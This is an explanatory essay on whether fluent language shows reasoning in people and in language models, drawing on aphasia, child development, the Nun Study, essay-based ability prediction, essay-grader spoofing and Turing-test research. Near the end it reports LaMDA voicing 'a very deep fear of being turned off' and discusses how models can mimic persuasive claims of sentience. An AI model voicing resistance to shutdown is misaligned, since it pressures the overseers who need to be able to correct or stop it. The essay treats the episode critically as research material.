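Adams thinks the same patients instead support the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that people think in an inner code, a "language of thought", which is structured like a language but is not English or any other natural language. On this view, S.A. lost his English but kept the code, which a listener cannot hear. Varley and colleagues allow for something similar, since their results fit either separate rules for arithmetic or a shared system that the patients can still access through numbers but not through sentences.

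### Did they need language to begin with?

S.A., S.O. and P.R. had used grammar for decades before they lost it. Perhaps learning a language built their ability to reason, and that ability remained after they lost the language. Varley and colleagues accept that this is possible, and no study of adults who lost their language can rule it out. This matters for the gardener, because the listener supposes she never had the construction.

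A person who grew up without language would be a better test. Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with severe hearing loss and had no real access to language until she got hearing aids at 32. She learned many words but very little grammar, and said things like "The frogs are the boy holding." She scored average or better on Picture Completion and on tests with blocks and jigsaw puzzles, but her Picture Arrangement scores remained in the impaired range. On another test, she solved every item that required completing a visual pattern, but only 20% of those that required working out a relation between shapes.

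Chelsea's results favor the view that language helps to build reasoning. Poor schooling alone is unlikely to explain them, because her parents had left school after the sixth and ninth grades and scored in the normal range. But Chelsea had missed the stories, reasons and explanations her parents had heard all their lives, as well as the grammar, so her case cannot separate the effect of sentence structure from the effect of everything else people learn through conversation.

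Some deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign may spend years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues emphasize that these children still learn mathematics, work out chains of cause and effect, and acquire a rich knowledge of the world. Some kinds of reasoning develop late, so a lack of language in childhood does harm, but it doesn't make complex thought impossible.

### Good grammar and weak reasoning

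People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, often speak fluently and colorfully although their average IQ is between 45 and 60. For years they were the standard example of people whose language was better than their reasoning. In *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli described a more striking example, a man called Christopher who had partly mastered at least 16 foreign languages. They also taught him Epun, an artificial language with rules they believed no natural language could have, and he made progress with that too.

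*On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind* (Bates, 1997) reviews the test results of a language savant studied by Smith and Tsimpli. He scored between 42 and 76 on nonverbal intelligence tests, where the population average is 100, and between 89 and 102 on verbal tests. On a vocabulary test he scored 121 in English, 114 in German and 110 in French. He did poorly on some tasks that required working out what other people were thinking. Smith and Tsimpli concluded that language does not depend on any prior cognitive ability.

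Bates thinks Christopher's case does not show that grammar can be learned without reasoning. Healthy children learn most of their grammar between the ages of about one and a half and three, so grammar cannot require more intelligence than a toddler has. Christopher's worst nonverbal scores matched those of a five-year-old. To show that grammar needs no reasoning at all, Smith and Tsimpli would have had to find someone who learned it without even a two-year-old's abilities. Bates also asks whether Christopher might have normal English and a serious visual and spatial impairment, since many nonverbal tests measure visual and spatial skills.

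The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues challenged the other half of the example, finding that people with Williams syndrome do not have intact language. On most language tests, older children and adolescents with the syndrome perform close to their mental age and below their actual age, and many grammatical problems persist into adulthood. Their unusually good memory for sounds, including new words, may make them seem more proficient than they are. Bates adds that young children with the syndrome learn language very late, and that their grammar begins to develop only when their vocabulary and general abilities are like those of an ordinary two-year-old.

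Fedorenko and colleagues still treat Williams syndrome as evidence that people can have near-typical language and impaired thought, because the basic ability to process words and build sentences is present. The disagreement is largely about how much a few grammatical errors matter. It is very important for theories of how the brain develops, but less so for a listener. If grammar requires only a toddler's intelligence, a well-formed sentence is good evidence that the speaker has at least that much but poor evidence of anything more, even if Karmiloff-Smith is right about the errors.

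Adults with brain damage show the same pattern more clearly. Fedorenko and colleagues report that many of them struggle to reason and solve problems but appear to keep full command of their language. Other researchers have proposed a similar separation between language and reasoning in language models.

### A child who says "would"

Young children can produce the right grammar and the right answer without necessarily doing the right reasoning. In *Children's use of counterfactual thinking in causal reasoning* (1996), Paul Harris, Tim German and Patrick Mills told three- and four-year-olds a story about a girl called Carol, who walks across a clean floor in muddy shoes and makes it dirty. They asked whether the floor would be dirty if she had taken her shoes off, and most of the children correctly said that it would not.

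Asked what the floor would be like if Carol had taken off her shoes, a child who says "It would be clean" has used a counterfactual marker and answered correctly. But the psychologists Eva Rafetseder and Josef Perner pointed out that children could answer such questions by basic conditional reasoning, which applies a general rule without considering what actually happened. A child could reason that people who take off their shoes don't leave mud, so the floor is clean. Counterfactual reasoning requires keeping the rest of Carol's afternoon as it was and changing only whether she took off her shoes.

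The two processes give different answers if a second child walks across the floor in muddy shoes. Even if Carol had taken hers off, the floor would still be dirty.

| How a child answers | Carol alone | Carol and a second muddy child |
|---|---|---|
| Says how the floor looks now | "dirty" (wrong) | "dirty" (right) |
| Applies the rule that clean feet leave a clean floor | "clean" (right) | "clean" (wrong) |
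| Changes only Carol's shoes | "clean" (right) | "dirty" (right) |

A researcher needs both versions, because a child can pass the harder one by reporting the state of the floor. Other well-known stories have the same weakness as the original. In one from 1998, Peter feels ill and goes to bed, then leaves to help put out a fire at the post office. Three-year-olds tended to have trouble saying where he would be if there had been no fire. But an older child who says "in bed" may be relying on the rule that ill people stay in bed.

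Children were much older before they succeeded when Rafetseder, Perner and colleagues used stories in which a general rule gives the wrong answer. In one story, a tall boy finds sweets on a high shelf and takes them to his room. If a small girl had come looking instead, the sweets would still be on the shelf, because she can't reach it. A child who reasons only that whoever looks for sweets takes them away will say the sweets would be in the girl's room. Most six-year-olds did not reason counterfactually on such problems. In *Counterfactual reasoning* (2013), Rafetseder, Maria Schwitalla and Perner report that children aged 9 to 11 did about as well as the six-year-olds, and that those aged 12 to 14 did almost as well as adults. A story with two pairs of muddy shoes also suggested that some children don't fully master this reasoning before the age of 12.

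Ten-year-olds can complain that they would have won if the referee had been fair, so it would be surprising if they could not reason about what might have been. The stories also test memory and knowledge of how people behave. Angela Nyhout and Patricia Ganea therefore replaced the characters with a physical device in *Mature counterfactual reasoning in 4- and 5-year-olds* (2019). Children learned that certain blocks made a box light up when placed on it. They then watched someone put two of these blocks on the box together, and had to say whether it would still have lit up without one of them. Four- and five-year-olds generally did well.

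In both the box task and the muddy floor story, either of two causes is enough to produce the effect, and the child has to imagine one removed and the other unchanged. But with the box, the remaining cause is a block visible to the child, who may only need to look at it and apply the rule that such blocks turn on the light. In the stories, the child has to decide which facts to keep, which is a large part of what makes counterfactual reasoning difficult. The results are compatible if preschoolers can reason this way when the relevant facts are obvious, and get better over many years at finding those facts for themselves.

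Neither side disputes that the wording of an answer doesn't show which process produced it. A four-year-old's "would" may come from either process, and the same child's "no" or pointed finger is just as informative, provided the two processes would lead to different answers to the question.

### Can a sentence structure teach a way of thinking?

Researchers have also asked whether grammar can help children acquire the ability to reason about false beliefs. Reasoning about false beliefs, like reasoning about counterfactuals, requires a person to keep in mind a situation that isn't real. In the usual test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. Most children under four point to the box, where the marble really is.

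English can describe a false belief using a verb such as "thinks" followed by a complement, a clause that completes the verb's meaning. In "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket", the complement is "that the marble is in the basket". If Sally is wrong, the complement is false but the whole sentence is true. In *Complements to cognition* (2002), Jill de Villiers and Jennie Pyers followed preschool children for about a year and found that their command of complements predicted how well they later understood false beliefs. The researchers suggest that the construction gives children a way to represent a belief that conflicts with reality.

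The order of events supports this idea but doesn't prove it. A child who talks a lot with adults may learn both complements and facts about other people's minds from those conversations, and pick up the grammar sooner. Training studies avoid this problem by teaching children the construction and then testing them. Fedorenko and colleagues cite several in which training on complements led to success on false-belief tasks, but they remain skeptical because the language network is already separate from the reasoning networks in young children. Yet a child could learn something important from sentences and then store it elsewhere in the brain, much as people can learn a route from spoken directions and later walk it without repeating them.

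Once adults understand beliefs, they do not seem to need complement clauses to reason about them. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* describes a patient, P.H., who had severe aphasia and failed on complement clauses in particular. But P.H. performed almost perfectly on false-belief tasks and did well on a nonverbal task about what one person thinks another believes. Conversely, *Mind over grammar* (Siegal and colleagues, 2001) cites studies of deaf children as evidence that knowing grammar is not enough for this kind of reasoning.

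*Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* reports that 14 people whose language was deteriorating because of a brain disease were less accurate than healthy people at judging whether the endings of silent videos fitted what the characters believed. Those who had more trouble repeating complex sentences tended to do worse. However, a progressive disease can damage several abilities as it spreads, so the scores could fall together even if neither ability depends on the other. P.H. is stronger evidence on whether adults need complements to reason about beliefs, because one person who succeeds without them is enough to show that they aren't necessary.

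The best evidence that language helps people learn to understand false beliefs comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began to create a new sign language after schools brought them together in the late 1970s and 1980s. Their early version had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, but younger children who joined later developed a richer version of the language. Pyers and Ann Senghas tested both generations in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), with a task that required very little language. The younger signers did better than the older ones, who generally failed even though they were adults with years of experience of other people, including people who were mistaken.

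Pyers and Senghas tested the signers again about two years later. By then, some of the older ones had learned more signs for mental states and had become better at understanding false beliefs. Ordinary social experience had not been enough for them, so the improvement probably came from something about the language or the conversations it made possible. The study tracked vocabulary, so it can't isolate the effect of complements, and the signers who learned new signs were not randomly selected. Of all the cases in which people lack a way to say something, this one comes closest to what the listener supposed about the gardener, because the adults did poorly even on a task that required almost no language. But they improved within two years, as adults, so they had never lacked the capacity to learn.

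## When does the form of writing predict measured ability?

Language and reasoning can be strongly correlated in people generally, despite exceptions such as S.A. and Christopher. Some short people are heavy, but knowing a stranger's height still helps in guessing his weight. Researchers have found correlations like this between how people write and how they later do on tests, mostly by comparing people with similar backgrounds who wrote about the same subject.

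### Ideas per ten words

The Nun Study is a long-term study of aging among American members of the School Sisters of Notre Dame. A few weeks before taking her vows, each sister had to write a short sketch of her life, and the convents kept the sketches. *Linguistic Ability in Early Life and Cognitive Function and Alzheimer's Disease* (Snowdon, Kemper and colleagues, 1996) compares the sketches that 93 sisters wrote at an average age of 22 with their results on tests of memory, language and other abilities about 58 years later.

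Their main measure was idea density, the average number of ideas per 10 words. An idea usually corresponds to a verb, adjective, adverb or prepositional phrase, and links between ideas, such as cause or order in time, also count. The sister with the lowest score began, "I was born in Eau Claire, Wis, on May 24, 1913", and finished the sentence with "and was baptized in St James Church". (The researchers changed names and dates.) They counted seven ideas:

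1. I was born.
2. The birth took place in Eau Claire.
3. It took place on May 24, 1913.
4. I was baptized.
5. The baptism took place in a church.
6. The church was St James.
7. The birth and the baptism both happened.

The sentence has 18 words, so its idea density is 7/18 × 10 = 3.9. The sister with the highest score began with a long sentence about her First Communion, which scored 8.6.

Sisters whose writing had low idea density tended to do worse on mental tests in old age. Of the 34 sisters in roughly the bottom third for density, 12 did poorly on a widely used test of general mental function. Only one of the other 59 did, judging by the odds ratio that Snowdon and colleagues report. The size of the difference is very uncertain because there were so few cases, but the pattern was similar on six other tests.

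Fourteen of the 93 sisters had died by the time of the analysis, and five of them had Alzheimer's disease, confirmed by examining their brains. All five had low idea density, and none of the other nine did. Such a perfect split is unlikely to hold up in a larger group. Among 11 deceased sisters from other convents, four of the five with Alzheimer's had low density, compared with two of the six without it. The likelihood ratio is 2.4, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

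Snowdon and colleagues also scored the grammatical complexity of the sisters' sentences, from 0 for one clause to 7 for several kinds of embedding. Complexity predicted the later test results less consistently than density did, and was only weakly related to Alzheimer's.

The sisters were unusually suitable for this kind of study because they had answered the same request at about the same length, then spent decades eating the same food and seeing the same doctors. Most had gone to college and become teachers, and the results were similar when only these sisters were analyzed. Density also seems fairly stable over time. When 47 of the sisters wrote new sketches in 1995, their scores correlated at 0.73 with those from the 1930s.

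### What the sketches leave open

Snowdon and colleagues had no test results from when the sisters were 22, so they could not check whether those who wrote less densely also reasoned less well at that age. Writing density predicted a later illness, but it could have done so without being related to reasoning at 22, because two measures can each correlate at 0.5 with the same illness and not correlate with each other.

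Low density may have reflected lower ability, which left the sisters with less spare mental capacity when the disease damaged their brains. Snowdon and colleagues had expected this explanation to fit. But the sisters whose writing had low density also had more of the tangles typical of Alzheimer's, so the researchers suggested that the low density might have been a very early effect of the disease. They could not rule out that low linguistic ability somehow speeds up the damage.

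Later evidence is mixed. *Propositional density* describes a study of people at risk of an inherited form of Alzheimer's. Those with a mutation for the disease did not write less densely than those without it, which is some evidence against an early effect. But people with APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, did write less densely. A 2009 study reported in *Time* fits the original explanation better, because it suggested that early language skills may protect people from symptoms even when their brains show damage.

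Abilities tested directly in adolescence also predict dementia. Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adolescent Cognitive Aptitudes and Later-in-Life Alzheimer Disease and Related Disorders*, linked Americans' high school test scores to diagnoses 53 years later. This makes it more plausible that idea density reflects some ability. But the strongest predictor was memory for words among women and mechanical reasoning among men. The sisters' sketches could therefore have predicted dementia because they reflected verbal memory, even if they were a poor measure of reasoning.

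### Essays by eleven-year-olds

A better test of the link would compare people's writing with their abilities at the same age. The National Child Development Study, which follows people born in Britain in one week of 1958, makes this possible. At 11, the children took ability tests and wrote essays imagining their lives at 25. Their teachers also rated them on general knowledge, number work, speaking and use of books, and described their behavior.

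Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used 10,511 of these essays, typically about 250 words long, to predict the test results. The predictions were based on several hundred measures of vocabulary, sentiment, readability and errors, and on embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers that a language model uses to represent the meaning of words in context. Wolfram combined several statistical methods to estimate how these features related to ability in some of the children, then checked the predictions on children whose results had not been used for the estimates.

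The measure of success was the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

The measure of accuracy is 0 if the predictions are no better than guessing the average for every child and 1 if they are perfect. Wolfram also predicted the same outcomes from the teachers' ratings and from the participants' genes. The table also shows roughly how large the errors would be on an IQ scale, where guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 15 points.

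| Information used | Variance explained, general ability at 11 | Typical error in IQ points | Variance explained, education by 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 57% | 10 | 26% |
| Teacher's ratings | 62% | 9 | 29% |
| Genes | 15% | 14 | 19% |
| All three | 70% | 8 | 38% |

One short essay was nearly as useful as the ratings of a teacher who knew the child, and much better than guessing. This is strong evidence that writing can carry information about ability. But a typical error of 10 points is large for a decision about one child. If an essay predicts an IQ of 100, the child's actual score could easily be 90 or 110.

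The essays explained 55% of the variance in verbal ability but only 37% in nonverbal ability, for which the teachers' ratings explained 45%. Part of the essays' predictive power therefore came from using language to predict verbal skill. But 37% is still substantial for tests that don't depend on verbal skill.

### Was it the form or the content?

Wolfram's results only partly separate how the children wrote from what they wrote about. Essay length was a poor guide to ability, since the full set of features often explained more than five times as much. Embeddings alone predicted ability almost as well as the full set, but they combine form and content. If children who imagined becoming doctors tended to have higher scores than those who imagined working on a farm, embeddings could help predict scores from the choice of job, however the children phrased it.

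There is some evidence that form mattered. The statistical methods repeatedly selected two measures of vocabulary variety. One of them, the number of different words divided by the square root of the total number of words, appeared in 96.6% of the models. A child can use varied words on any subject, so this measure is closer to pure form than an embedding is. A researcher could test its importance by asking children to retell the same story, which would keep the content much more similar.

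A measure of form may reflect a child's circumstances as well as ability. *Language skills in student essays* reports that children from lower social classes in the same study made more spelling mistakes and used less varied vocabulary. A model trained on these essays can use such differences to improve its predictions. It may do so without distinguishing a child who had trouble reasoning from one who grew up with fewer books.

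The essays were much less useful for predicting other things. They explained only 8% of the variance in motivation at school. *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (Kua, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used them to predict which of 7,226 participants would have probable depressive symptoms at 23. The paper compared several language models with a simple calculation from six facts, including the child's sex, father's social class and tested ability. Given one person with symptoms and one without, the calculation gave the higher risk to the one with symptoms 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model in the main comparison.

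Kua and colleagues then split each trained model's essay score into the part that the six facts could account for and a remainder. The remainder predicted depression little or no better than chance. The essays had predicted it mostly because they reflected things such as sex and ability, which researchers could measure in other ways. The sisters' sketches could have predicted Alzheimer's for a similar reason, but Snowdon and colleagues would have needed tests from the sisters' youth to find out.

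### High marks for nonsense

Automated essay graders use similar measures to judge writing quality, and some tests use them alongside human graders. They can grade large batches of ordinary essays quite well. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* cites a 2012 University of Akron study that found little difference between human and machine grades.

Les Perelman, a retired MIT professor, thought essay-scoring machines were rewarding features that merely tend to accompany good writing. To demonstrate this, he developed the BABEL Generator (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator), which produces grammatical but meaningless essays. It writes one in less than two seconds, according to Engadget's *Essay generator can spew out BS, still get you an 'A'* (2014). Perelman submitted a BABEL essay to MY Access!, a writing program that used the same scoring technology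 as a graduate business school admissions test, and the essay received 5.4 out of 6.

*BABEL Generator* reports that the essays consistently scored well on every system Perelman tried. These included e-rater, which provides one of the two scores for each essay on the Graduate Record Exam, an American test for graduate school applicants. The National Education Policy Center describes software that favored long essays, more paragraphs, and long, rare words, regardless of whether the argument made sense. Perelman's results show that an essay could score high without containing any reasoning. Because he was trying to fool the systems, his results can't show how often they misjudge students who are trying to write well.

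Idea density has the same weakness. In the invented sentence "The green, quiet, angry Tuesday slept heavily under yesterday", a coder could count six ideas in nine words: a verb, three adjectives, an adverb and a prepositional phrase. That is 6.7 ideas per ten words, well above the score for the sister's sensible sentence about her birth and baptism. This does not undermine the Nun Study, because the sisters had no reason to write nonsense and had never heard of idea density.

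Educational Testing Service, which makes e-rater, responded by developing a way to detect such essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023), in *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*, describe training a classifier on nonsensical computer-generated essays and essays by people writing in good faith. But *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* argues that this solves a problem that does not exist. BABEL was a research tool meant to show that students could add the rewarded features to their own incoherent essays, and students can still do so even if e-rater detects BABEL's particular kind of nonsense.

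### Letters that anyone can generate

Employers face a similar problem with cover letters. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for small programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a price and a short written proposal. The data covered about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT was released during this period, in November 2022, and the website introduced a tool that writes proposals for workers in April 2023.

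Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal on nine criteria. Five counted double and concerned how closely the worker had tailored the proposal to the job. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The total ranged from 0 to 18, and workers got no credit for tailoring if they had copied nearly all of the text from another of their proposals. The researchers also used the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application as a measure of effort.

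Before ChatGPT, proposals that took longer to write generally scored higher, even among proposals by the same worker. Workers who took longer were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating if hired. Employers could not see how long anyone had taken, but a tailored proposal gave them a clue. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. It is informative when good workers find it worth the effort and others don't.

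The situation was very different in the later sample, which covers jobs posted after March 26, 2024:

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | Later sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | About 0 |

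Proposals written with the website's tool had an average score of 11.9, and those that took longer to write tended to score lower. Scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike. But employers could no longer tell much from a higher score about how the job would go.

Language models may also have changed the jobs and how well workers could do them, so the proposals may not explain the whole difference. To isolate the proposals' effect, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using the earlier data and simulated what would happen if written proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. "Ability" here means value to an employer, and reasoning is only part of that.

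### Why a reliable sign can stop working

Tailoring a proposal took little effort even before ChatGPT, when workers spent about a minute and a half on an average application, including reading the job description. Tailoring was informative because better workers did it more often, and employers could learn this from experience.

A model or a reader can be calibrated on people whose ability is known, by learning how often a feature of their writing goes with that ability. Wolfram's model was calibrated on British children born in 1958, and the employers had in effect calibrated their judgments on applicants who wrote their own proposals. Calibration can make even a superficial feature useful for predicting ability, but only for people and conditions similar to those used in the calibration.

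Other signs are informative because they are hard to produce without the ability. The boys in Labov's study who heard a sentence in Standard English and repeated it in their own dialect had to understand it first. A listener can infer this without statistics on Harlem teenagers. A programmer who finds and fixes an unfamiliar bug has to work out what is wrong, however her proposal is written.

A calibrated sign of ability can become much less informative when people change how they write. Suppose that 60% of capable workers and 20% of the others tailor their proposals. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a tailored proposal raises a 50% probability that a worker is capable to 75%. Now suppose that 80% of both groups start using a tool that always produces a tailored proposal, while the rest write as before. Then 92% of capable workers and 84% of the others submit tailored proposals. The ratio falls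 to 1.1, and a tailored proposal raises the probability from 50% to only about 52%.

In this example, an untailored proposal halves the odds that the worker is capable, just as it did before the tool arrived, because only people who write their own proposals can produce one. But employers see them much less often, and these proposals would become misleading if the most capable workers were the ones who avoided the tool.

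Applying a model to a new population can cause errors even if everyone writes without help. A girl who moved to Britain a year ago may misspell many English words and use a narrow vocabulary, yet reason better than most of her classmates. A model calibrated on the 1958 children would probably underestimate her, much as the language models in Hofmann and colleagues' study judged writers by their dialect. Wolfram warns that the results may not apply to today's pupils, in Britain or elsewhere.

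Researchers can sometimes fix this by recalibrating. With essays and test results from enough recent immigrants, they could learn which features still predict ability in that group. Recalibration is less useful when a tool writes the text, because the features that used to distinguish people may no longer depend on the writer. Researchers also have to recalibrate again when people learn what earns a high score, as Perelman did with the essay graders.

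Signs that are hard to produce have a different weakness, because someone else may have produced them. The applicant may have got a working bug fix from a friend or a language model, so an employer can find out more by watching her work on a new bug. Snowdon and colleagues took a similar precaution by using only handwritten sketches and confirming with ten of the sisters that nobody had helped them. Handwriting would be a weaker safeguard today, since anyone can copy out a page that a language model wrote.

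## Does fluent language show that a language model can reason?

A cover letter written by a language model gives an employer little information about the applicant, but it might give her some about the model. The letter is well organized, and its reasons lead up to its conclusion. If she asks the model about a failed garden, it will readily produce a counterfactual such as "if it had rained, the plants would have grown". If a person had written these things, they would be fairly good evidence that the person could reason.

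Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly from the web. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error. Developers usually then train the model further, for example on people's ratings of its answers. People wrote the original text, and it is full of the constructions they use when they reason. A model reduces its errors by producing those constructions where people would, whether or not it can do the reasoning behind them. Training on human text therefore raises P(form | no capacity), the probability that a speaker who lacks the ability will use the form.

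In the gardener example, the invented figures gave the "if it had rained" construction a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.05 = 12, so hearing it raised a 50% probability to 92%. Suppose a language model without the ability would use the construction with a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.05. The ratio falls to 0.6/0.55, or about 1.1, and the construction raises a 50% probability only to about 52%. Its absence lowers the probability only to 47%.

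### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some people later used the test to define intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The philosopher Ned Block tries to refute this definition in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by describing a machine that satisfies it without being intelligent.

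Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side always makes sense. The list is finite because there is a limit to how many letters anyone can type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next message, it does the same with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" even though it may be witty, because the programmers thought of all its jokes in advance.

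Block compares the system to someone playing chess against two grandmasters at once. The player copies one grandmaster's opening move in the other game, copies the reply back into the first game, and so on. This produces excellent moves without the player needing to know why they are good. Block concludes that good conversation doesn't show how a system produced it, and that whether the system is intelligent depends partly on that process.

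Nobody could build the full machine. In Block's rough calculation, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's test needs about 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition.

That is a good answer to someone defending the definition, but a person judging a real system wants to know what probably produced its replies, and a machine too large for the universe is not a serious candidate. As direct evidence against pure copying, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, cite a study of GPT-2, an early language model. The sequences of up to four words that it produced often appeared in its training text, but most of the longer ones were new.

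A system can do more than copy and still not reason. Block suggests that a smaller list of conversations, plus some tricks, might do as well in the test as most people. He takes the tricks from ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that looked for key words. It could answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The realistic worry about a language model is that it uses a vast number of much better tricks instead of reasoning.

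### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things people use the expressions to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here, E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains the pairs (e, i) where someone can use e to convey i. Understanding e means working out i. A system that has received only expressions has no way to learn which intents go with them.

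They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus can handle small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied that way to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with a similar plea, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

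A took the message about the catapult as praise because she assumed its sender meant something by it. Labov was also generous when he supplied the missing steps in Larry's argument about heaven. A person reading a language model's answer can easily fill a gap in its reasoning in the same way, without noticing.

Bender and Koller's conclusion applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a system might learn some meaning from photographs, from questions paired with correct answers, or from computer code that includes sample inputs and outputs, though they think it would need some help from its designers to learn from the code. Developers now also train most widely used models on instructions and human ratings, and often on images. Such a model can probably give sensible advice to the person facing a bear in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, but this doesn't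 refute their argument, because the model's training included more than text prediction.

Their argument is also about meaning, and a system may be able to reason about things it can't identify. The octopus could learn to infer from "the rope is longer than the pole" and "the pole is longer than the plank" that the rope is longer than the plank, without ever having seen a rope. The unschooled adults in the study by Dias and colleagues reasoned accurately about a distant planet they had never seen, though unlike the octopus, they knew what the words meant.

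### What prediction might require

A more ambitious reply is that predicting text well may require a model of what the text is about. Suppose a document lists a bank account's opening balance, four deposits and three withdrawals, followed by the closing balance. A system that has learned only what such documents look like will predict a plausible closing balance, but predicting the correct one for an account it has never encountered requires some process equivalent to addition and subtraction. Training favors such a process because it reduces prediction errors.

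Models learn a good deal about grammatical structure by predicting text. In "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although six words come between them. Mahowald and colleagues report that models choose the right verb well above chance in such sentences, and can do so even when the sentence is nonsense. Models are also somewhat sensitive to a pattern that occurred only 58 times in a collection of 7 billion sentences, as in "Surprising though I know it may be".

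These results concern grammar, but keeping track of money or a chain of causes may be much harder to learn from text. Mahowald and colleagues think language models can acquire many abilities that aren't specific to language, because people put so much of their knowledge and reasoning into words. How much models acquire depends on what the text contains and how they use it. The bank account example gives a reason to expect some reasoning to emerge, but a confidently worded paragraph about a balance isn't evidence that it has emerged unless the balance is correct.

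### Good at language, good at thought

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is command of the rules and patterns of a language. Functional competence is the ability to use language to reason, track a situation and act in the world. The distinction comes from research on the human brain, including studies of patients like S.A.

A model can be fluent without reasoning well. Models handle the construction in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" quite well, but Mahowald and colleagues report that they can have trouble inferring from such a sentence that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be better too. A listener who only heard the model use the construction would miss this weakness.

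A model can learn grammar from little text. In a 2023 competition, developers trained models on about as much text as a ten-year-old might have heard. The best one scored 86% on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, compared with 89% for people. Grammar therefore can't do much to distinguish such a small model from a far more capable one. Functional competence improved less consistently with more text, and developers often had to add training for particular tasks.

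Mahowald and colleagues describe the functional competence of the models they reviewed as patchy, but developers have since replaced those models. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) also questions their sharp distinction between language and thought. Even if the two use different mechanisms in an adult brain, they may not have developed separately. However, fluency is unreliable evidence of reasoning as long as a model can be fluent without much reasoning, whatever its mechanisms. For example, GPT-2 could write "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is good English but makes little sense.

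Mahowald and colleagues call the inference from fluent text to rich knowledge and reasoning the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. It is less of a mistake when people judge each other, since the essays in Wolfram's study helped predict children's abilities. But people calibrated these judgments on other people, so the judgments may not hold for language models. Mahowald and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of concluding that a system that reasons badly must have learned little about language.

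### Signs learned from the people who read them

In 2022, a Google engineer called Blake Lemoine leaked a conversation with LaMDA, one of the company's language models, because he had come to believe that it could feel. LaMDA's output included the phrase "a very deep fear of being turned off". *To know if we've created sentient AI*, an essay by the philosopher Kristin Andrews with Jonathan Birch, begins with this exchange.

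A person's report of being afraid is good evidence of feeling. But LaMDA's training text contained many such reports, as well as discussions of how a computer might convince someone that it was sentient, meaning capable of feeling. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. They define gaming as non-sentient systems using human-generated training data to mimic behavior likely to persuade people that the systems are sentient (essay excerpt reprinted in YFile, York University's news site, 2023). A system can do this without intending to deceive. They argue that when a system does this, its behavior stops being evidence of sentience.

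In an interview in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch contrasts language models with mice. A researcher who sees a mouse behave as though it can feel doesn't have to worry that the mouse knows what humans find persuasive, but a researcher studying a language model does have that worry. The training text can make a model about as likely to say it can feel whether or not it can, which brings the likelihood ratio in the formula close to 1. LaMDA's plea was therefore not evidence that it could feel or that it couldn't.

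A language model can learn where people use thoughtful-sounding phrases, such as "on the other hand" or "let me reconsider", without learning to weigh or reconsider anything. But reasoning, unlike feeling, often produces a result that an observer can check. A system can imitate the style of someone multiplying two seven-digit numbers and still get the answer wrong. If it keeps giving correct products for numbers it has never encountered, something in the system must be doing the calculation.

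### Why judges mistook a model for a person

Language models have passed Turing's test in its original form, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants, who took turns as the judge and the human partner. Each judge exchanged messages with both partners for up to five minutes before deciding which was human. A judge who could not tell them apart would choose the machine half the time.

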